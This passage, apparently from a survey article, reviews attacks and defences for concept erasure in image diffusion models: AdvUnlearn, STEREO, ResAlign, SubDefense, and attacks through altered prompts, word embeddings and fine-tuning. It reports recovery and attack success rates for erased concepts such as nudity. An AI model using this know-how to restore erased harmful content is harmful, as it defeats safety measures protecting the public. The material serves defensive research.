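| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
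| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

Zhang's search alone can overstate how robust a method is. Against RECE, it recovers the erased concept in only 7.2% of pictures, while textual inversion recovers it in 58.2%. STEREO does well throughout the table, but its recovery rate rose to 21.2% when the original model ran ten steps instead of five. The two most resistant methods also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. AdvUnlearn, Zhang's later attempt to train erased models against such attacks, faces the same problem.

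Some of these tests give the model information about the concept, so recovery does not prove that the erased model had kept it. When the original model does the first steps, part of the concept may already be in the picture. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) found that light retraining often brings back concepts erased by ESD and UCE, and inferred that these methods only suppress them, but retraining can also teach a model something new. The noise test is better evidence because random noise carries no information about churches or parachutes, even though Lu and colleagues kept the best of several pictures each time. Together with the results from altered text, it is fairly strong evidence that ESD and UCE leave much of a concept in place.

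A newer audit by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, had more mixed results. They compared the internal activity of original and erased models using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates this activity into many features. They picked out a few dozen features that responded less to the concept after erasure. During generation, they added the original model's response for those features back into the erased model, without changing the prompt or the parameters. Among the combinations of six erasure methods and thirteen concepts, 67 were suitable for testing. The concept returned in 26 of 28 cases for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

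These counts are probably too high. Shi and colleagues call them exploratory because they had seen some test results before settling on the method. A concept also counted as recovered if either of two versions of the audit recovered it. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 76% of pictures in the exploratory run, but in 7 of 48 (15%) when they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new pictures. The detector also accepted fragments, such as cat fur with no cat. In a separate sample, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 after a random intervention.

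The audit also supplies information from the original model. This added signal could produce the concept even when the prompt did not include it, and Shi and colleagues leave open how much the erased models had retained. Failing to recover a concept also does not show that it is gone. The features they selected brought back Van Gogh's style in at most 15% of pictures, but a cruder signal, the average difference in activity between prompts with and without the style, restored his brushwork.

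## Training image generators to keep concepts erased

Researchers commonly defend image classifiers against adversarial examples with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attack the current version of the model and train it to resist those attacks. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to concept erasure. Its method, AdvUnlearn, was presented at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. It reduced the attack success rate for nudity to 21.13%, compared with 73.24% for ESD. The main difficulty was doing this without degrading the model's other images.

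### Two nested problems

AdvUnlearn trains in 1,000 rounds, each with an inner and an outer step. The inner step holds the model fixed and searches for an altered prompt that brings the erased concept back. The outer step holds that prompt fixed and uses ESD's rule to update the model to erase the concept under that prompt. The next round's search is then run against the updated model.

In the original form of adversarial training, the attacker's objective is the exact opposite of the defender's. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker and defender separate objectives, so they could combine an existing erasure method with an existing attack on it.

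They measured robustness with the 2023 search and image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). The table shows how the design developed, using its nudity results on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Image network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
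| ESD with plain adversarial training | Image network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same with a penalty for drift | Image network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn, final version | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Plain adversarial training made the model harder to attack but visibly worse at drawing harmless things. ESD's rule covers only the concept to be erased, and nothing in it holds the rest of the model in place while the inner step keeps supplying new prompts to push away from. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts:

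ℓ(θ, c′) = ℓ_ESD(θ, c′) + γ E[ ‖ε_θ(x_t, r, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, r, t)‖² ]

Here c′ is the altered prompt from the inner step, and ℓ_ESD measures how far the model departs from ESD's rule for that prompt. The second term compares the noise predictions of the new model θ and the frozen original θ* for a harmless prompt r, averaged over such prompts. The weight of this penalty is γ, which is 0.3 for nudity.

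The harmless prompts have the form "a photo of" some object, with the objects taken from a standard image collection. A language model removed any that might lead to nudity, which left 243, and each round uses five of them. Without this filtering, attacks on the final version succeeded 38.03% of the time instead of 21.13%, presumably because the penalty preserved some of what the other term was meant to erase.

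The penalty also reduces robustness. As γ rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the attack success rate against the final version rose from 13.18% to 36.63%. On the image network, the penalty restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the robustness.

### From the image network to the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues solved this by moving the training to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that the image network uses to guide the picture. The encoder has fewer parameters, and other diffusion models might be able to reuse it. With the same penalty, the attack success rate fell from 64.79% to 21.13%, and FID improved slightly.

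Moving ESD to the text encoder without the adversarial training or the penalty gives an even lower attack success rate, 3.52%, but the FID of 59.10 means that the model has become bad at drawing in general, including drawing nudity. EraseDiff, another erasure method, is an extreme case, with an attack success rate of 2.11% and an FID of 233.31. It produced much the same picture whatever the prompt. SalUn, a less extreme case, was more robust than AdvUnlearn, with an attack success rate of 11.27%, but its FID was 33.62.

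AdvUnlearn makes altered prompts less effective, but it trains only the text encoder, so the image network keeps everything it had learned about nudity. Anyone with the model's files can restore the original model by putting the original encoder back. For openly published models, AdvUnlearn therefore has the same weakness as the safety filter that users could switch off.

AdvUnlearn's nudity result reflects more than memorising one attack. The inner step of its training has the same objective as P4D, a rival attack method from 2023, which succeeded 19.72% of the time. The 2023 search by Zhang's team has a different objective, yet its success rate was similar, at 21.13%. That figure may somewhat overstate AdvUnlearn's resistance, because Zhang and colleagues compared several design choices on this same measure. Using harmless prompts from ImageNet instead of COCO, for example, would have given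 45.07%.

### Styles, objects and other models

AdvUnlearn did even better on styles and objects. The last column of this table is for an attack that targets the model's internal representations of words instead of the prompt text.

| Erased concept | ESD, altered text | AdvUnlearn, altered text | AdvUnlearn, altered word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 28% |
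| Church | 60% | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 48% | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 44% |

These gains came with little loss of image quality. FID was 16.96 after erasing Van Gogh's style and 18.06 after erasing churches, both better than ESD's. Training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough to erase styles and objects, but erasing nudity required training many more layers. A plausible reason is that prompting a painter's style depends mostly on the painter's name, while many ordinary words can lead to a nude image.

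The last column shows the most serious limit in the paper's own data, which is that the erasure fails against someone who can feed numbers directly into the model. Zhang and colleagues were not surprised, since this kind of attack has far more freedom than one restricted to real words and can even teach a model to draw objects it never saw in training.

After AdvUnlearn erased nudity, the generator's pictures still looked realistic but matched their prompts less closely, which FID does not measure. The CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 0.311 to 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD.

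Training is slow because each round includes an inner search of 30 steps. A round takes 78.57 seconds on a single GPU, so the whole run lasts about 22 hours. A version with a one-step inner search takes 12.13 seconds per round, or under three and a half hours in total, but attacks on it succeed 28.87% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also put the trained text encoder into other models without further training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is very close to 1.4, it reduced the attack success rate from 95.74% to 16.20%. It was much less effective in two less similar models, reducing the rate from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper.

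### Later comparisons

Later researchers mostly agree that AdvUnlearn resists attacks that alter text well, but resists those that alter word representations poorly. In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training leaves "blind spots" among the word representations. Their method uses adversarial training only to collect a varied set of successful attacks, then returns to the original model and erases the concept once, against the whole set.

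Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026), in *BARRIER*, report results for AdvUnlearn and STEREO on nudity. Two attacks on the prompt succeeded against AdvUnlearn 3.40% and 0.00% of the time. The attack on word representations succeeded 66.31% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 4.21% of the time against STEREO. This test differs from Zhang's, so the figures do not show that AdvUnlearn got better at one thing and worse at another. *UnHype* (2026) reports the same 3.40% and 0.00%, measured on 95 prompts. The match suggests that the two papers share one set of measurements, which should count as a single test.

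*AEGIS* is more critical, stating that AdvUnlearn fails to defend against the 2023 search. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a defence. An attack success rate of 21.13% is much lower than ESD's, but an attacker who succeeds with one prompt in five needs only a few prompts.

Separate evidence supports adversarial training. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested Receler, another adversarially trained method, and found that the erased concept appeared in about 15% of pictures with or without adversarial prompts. For ESD, adversarial prompts raised the figure from 26.5% to 66.7%. Newer methods are also much faster. The one in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) erases a concept in four minutes, though it too remains vulnerable to the attack on word representations.

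*SuMa* (2025), which compares robust erasure methods on narrow concepts such as garbage trucks, reports that STEREO withstands the attack on word representations but reduces image quality, while AdvUnlearn does not withstand it. Lu and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on attacks through text and word representations alone. One method they tested resisted both kinds of attack, yet recognisably filled in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

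The usual quality measures miss some of the damage from robust erasure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, studied harmless things that tend to appear alongside an erased concept. After AdvUnlearn or STEREO had erased nudity, the models often failed to draw a person, even for the prompt "A person". Similarly, erasing Van Gogh also removed stars, and erasing the tench also removed fresh water.

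FID and the CLIP score don't reveal this because they average over thousands of varied pictures. Kim and colleagues had people count how often the harmless concept appeared, then built an automatic score that agreed closely with the counts (a correlation of 0.905). They also criticise the usual lists of harmless prompts as too generic, a criticism that applies to AdvUnlearn's photos of objects. Losing the ability to depict people is a significant loss, so AdvUnlearn's FID of 19.34 for nudity overstates what the model can still do.

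Nearly all of this evidence is from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model. Studies of newer generators cover other erasure methods, and a low attack success rate on these generators may only mean that the attack was unsuitable. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion often fail on Flux, a newer generator that processes prompts differently, but that traces of erased concepts persist there. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) found that prompts from the 2023 search gave inconsistent results on SDXL-Turbo, and recommends attacks made for that model. Neither study shows how well AdvUnlearn would work on these models, and the weak result for DreamShaper is a reason for caution.

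### Harmless fine-tuning and added safeguards

AdvUnlearn relies on the model staying unchanged after the erasure, but people often fine-tune image generators on a few of their own pictures to add a face or a drawing style. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated pictures could bring erased concepts back. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, measured how fine-tuning affects AdvUnlearn.

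Li and colleagues took models with sexual content erased and trained each for 200 steps on one of two collections of harmless pictures. They then gave the models prompts that tend to produce sexual images and counted how many of the results a detector flagged. The figures are averages of three runs. ResAlign is their own method.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
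|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.77% | 16.61% | 22.09% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.83% | 10.38% | 29.75% |
| ResAlign | 0.14% | 1.86% | 6.87% |

The original model, with nothing erased, scored 35.98%. Fine-tuning on DiffusionDB therefore reversed most of AdvUnlearn's erasure and left it worse than ESD, although it had been much better before fine-tuning. Resistance to altered prompts evidently does not extend to changes in the model's parameters.

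Li and colleagues suggest that existing methods make a model safe only at its exact current parameters, so even a small change to them can bring the content back. ResAlign simulates many kinds of fine-tuning during erasure and penalises whatever harmful ability returns. It also remained effective on newer models, including SDXL, where the flagged share rose from 3.3% to at most 5.9%. Li and colleagues doubt that any method can fully withstand deliberate training on harmful pictures, because a capable model can always relearn the concept.

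A common safeguard steers an image generator away from a list of unwanted words while it generates a picture. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such safeguards, SLD and SAFREE, could make up for imperfect erasure in models that had concepts erased with a method called DUO. In one version, DUO alone blocked nudity for 92.63% of adversarial prompts. Adding SLD raised this to 93.68%, and adding SAFREE lowered it to 84.21%. Shin and colleagues argue that erasure has already taught the model to ignore the listed words, so the safeguard has nothing left to steer away from.

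The title of their paper is a little too strong. On the most lightly erased model, SLD raised the share of violent prompts blocked from 18.67% to 58.00%, but it also reduced the pictures' similarity to the original model's from 0.92 to 0.83. A more strongly erased model blocked 61.33% without any safeguard, at a similarity of 0.82, so the developer could have got about the same result by erasing more strongly.

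Shin and colleagues replaced the word list with a representation of the concept recovered from the erased model. For one version of DUO, this raised the share of nudity prompts that SLD blocked from 71.58% to 98.95%, but similarity fell from 0.74 to 0.63. They did not test AdvUnlearn, so it is unclear whether it is compatible with such safeguards.

### Blocking what the vocabulary retains

Zhang's later work on the subject also finds what an erased model has kept and uses it to build a defence. Siyi Chen and Qing Qu of the University of Michigan wrote *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) with Zhang, by then at Amazon, and Sijia Liu. They revised it in October 2026.

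A text encoder first uses a table to convert each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called a token embedding. Chen and colleagues searched for combinations of ordinary embeddings that still evoke an erased concept. People can read these combinations because they consist of real words, so they show what erasure leaves behind more concretely than a meaningless string of altered text does. After ESD had erased garbage trucks, for instance, the model still connected the concept with "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill".

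Their defence, SubDefense, treats each combination as a direction in the space of embeddings and removes that direction from the whole vocabulary:

v_i ← v_i − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ v_i

The columns of V are the directions to block, and v_i is the embedding of the i-th entry in the table. The subtracted term is the part of v_i that lies along the blocked directions. Subtracting it removes much of the meaning of words closely related to the erased concept and hardly changes unrelated words. A developer can add the method to a model that has already undergone erasure, without retraining the image network.

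With 100 directions blocked, SubDefense reduced the 2023 search's success rate against ESD on nudity from 51.11% to 4.56%, while FID rose from 18.23 to 19.20. The success rate of Chen and colleagues' own attack fell from 97.56% to 42.33%. The attack on word representations that had caused problems for AdvUnlearn still succeeded 75.67% of the time, down from 85.11%. Blocking more directions reduced this to 8.89%, but image quality deteriorated sharply beyond 100 directions.

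Even these figures for word representations assume that the developer controls how the model runs. An attacker can get around an edited vocabulary by supplying a new embedding, so SubDefense also has to remove the blocked directions from that embedding. Someone running the model on their own computer could skip that step.

SubDefense also works on top of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues' attack on STEREO succeeded in 21.67% of nudity cases, and blocking 20 directions reduced this to 6.67%. They present the method as an addition to robust erasure, not a replacement, and acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defence can still exploit what remains.
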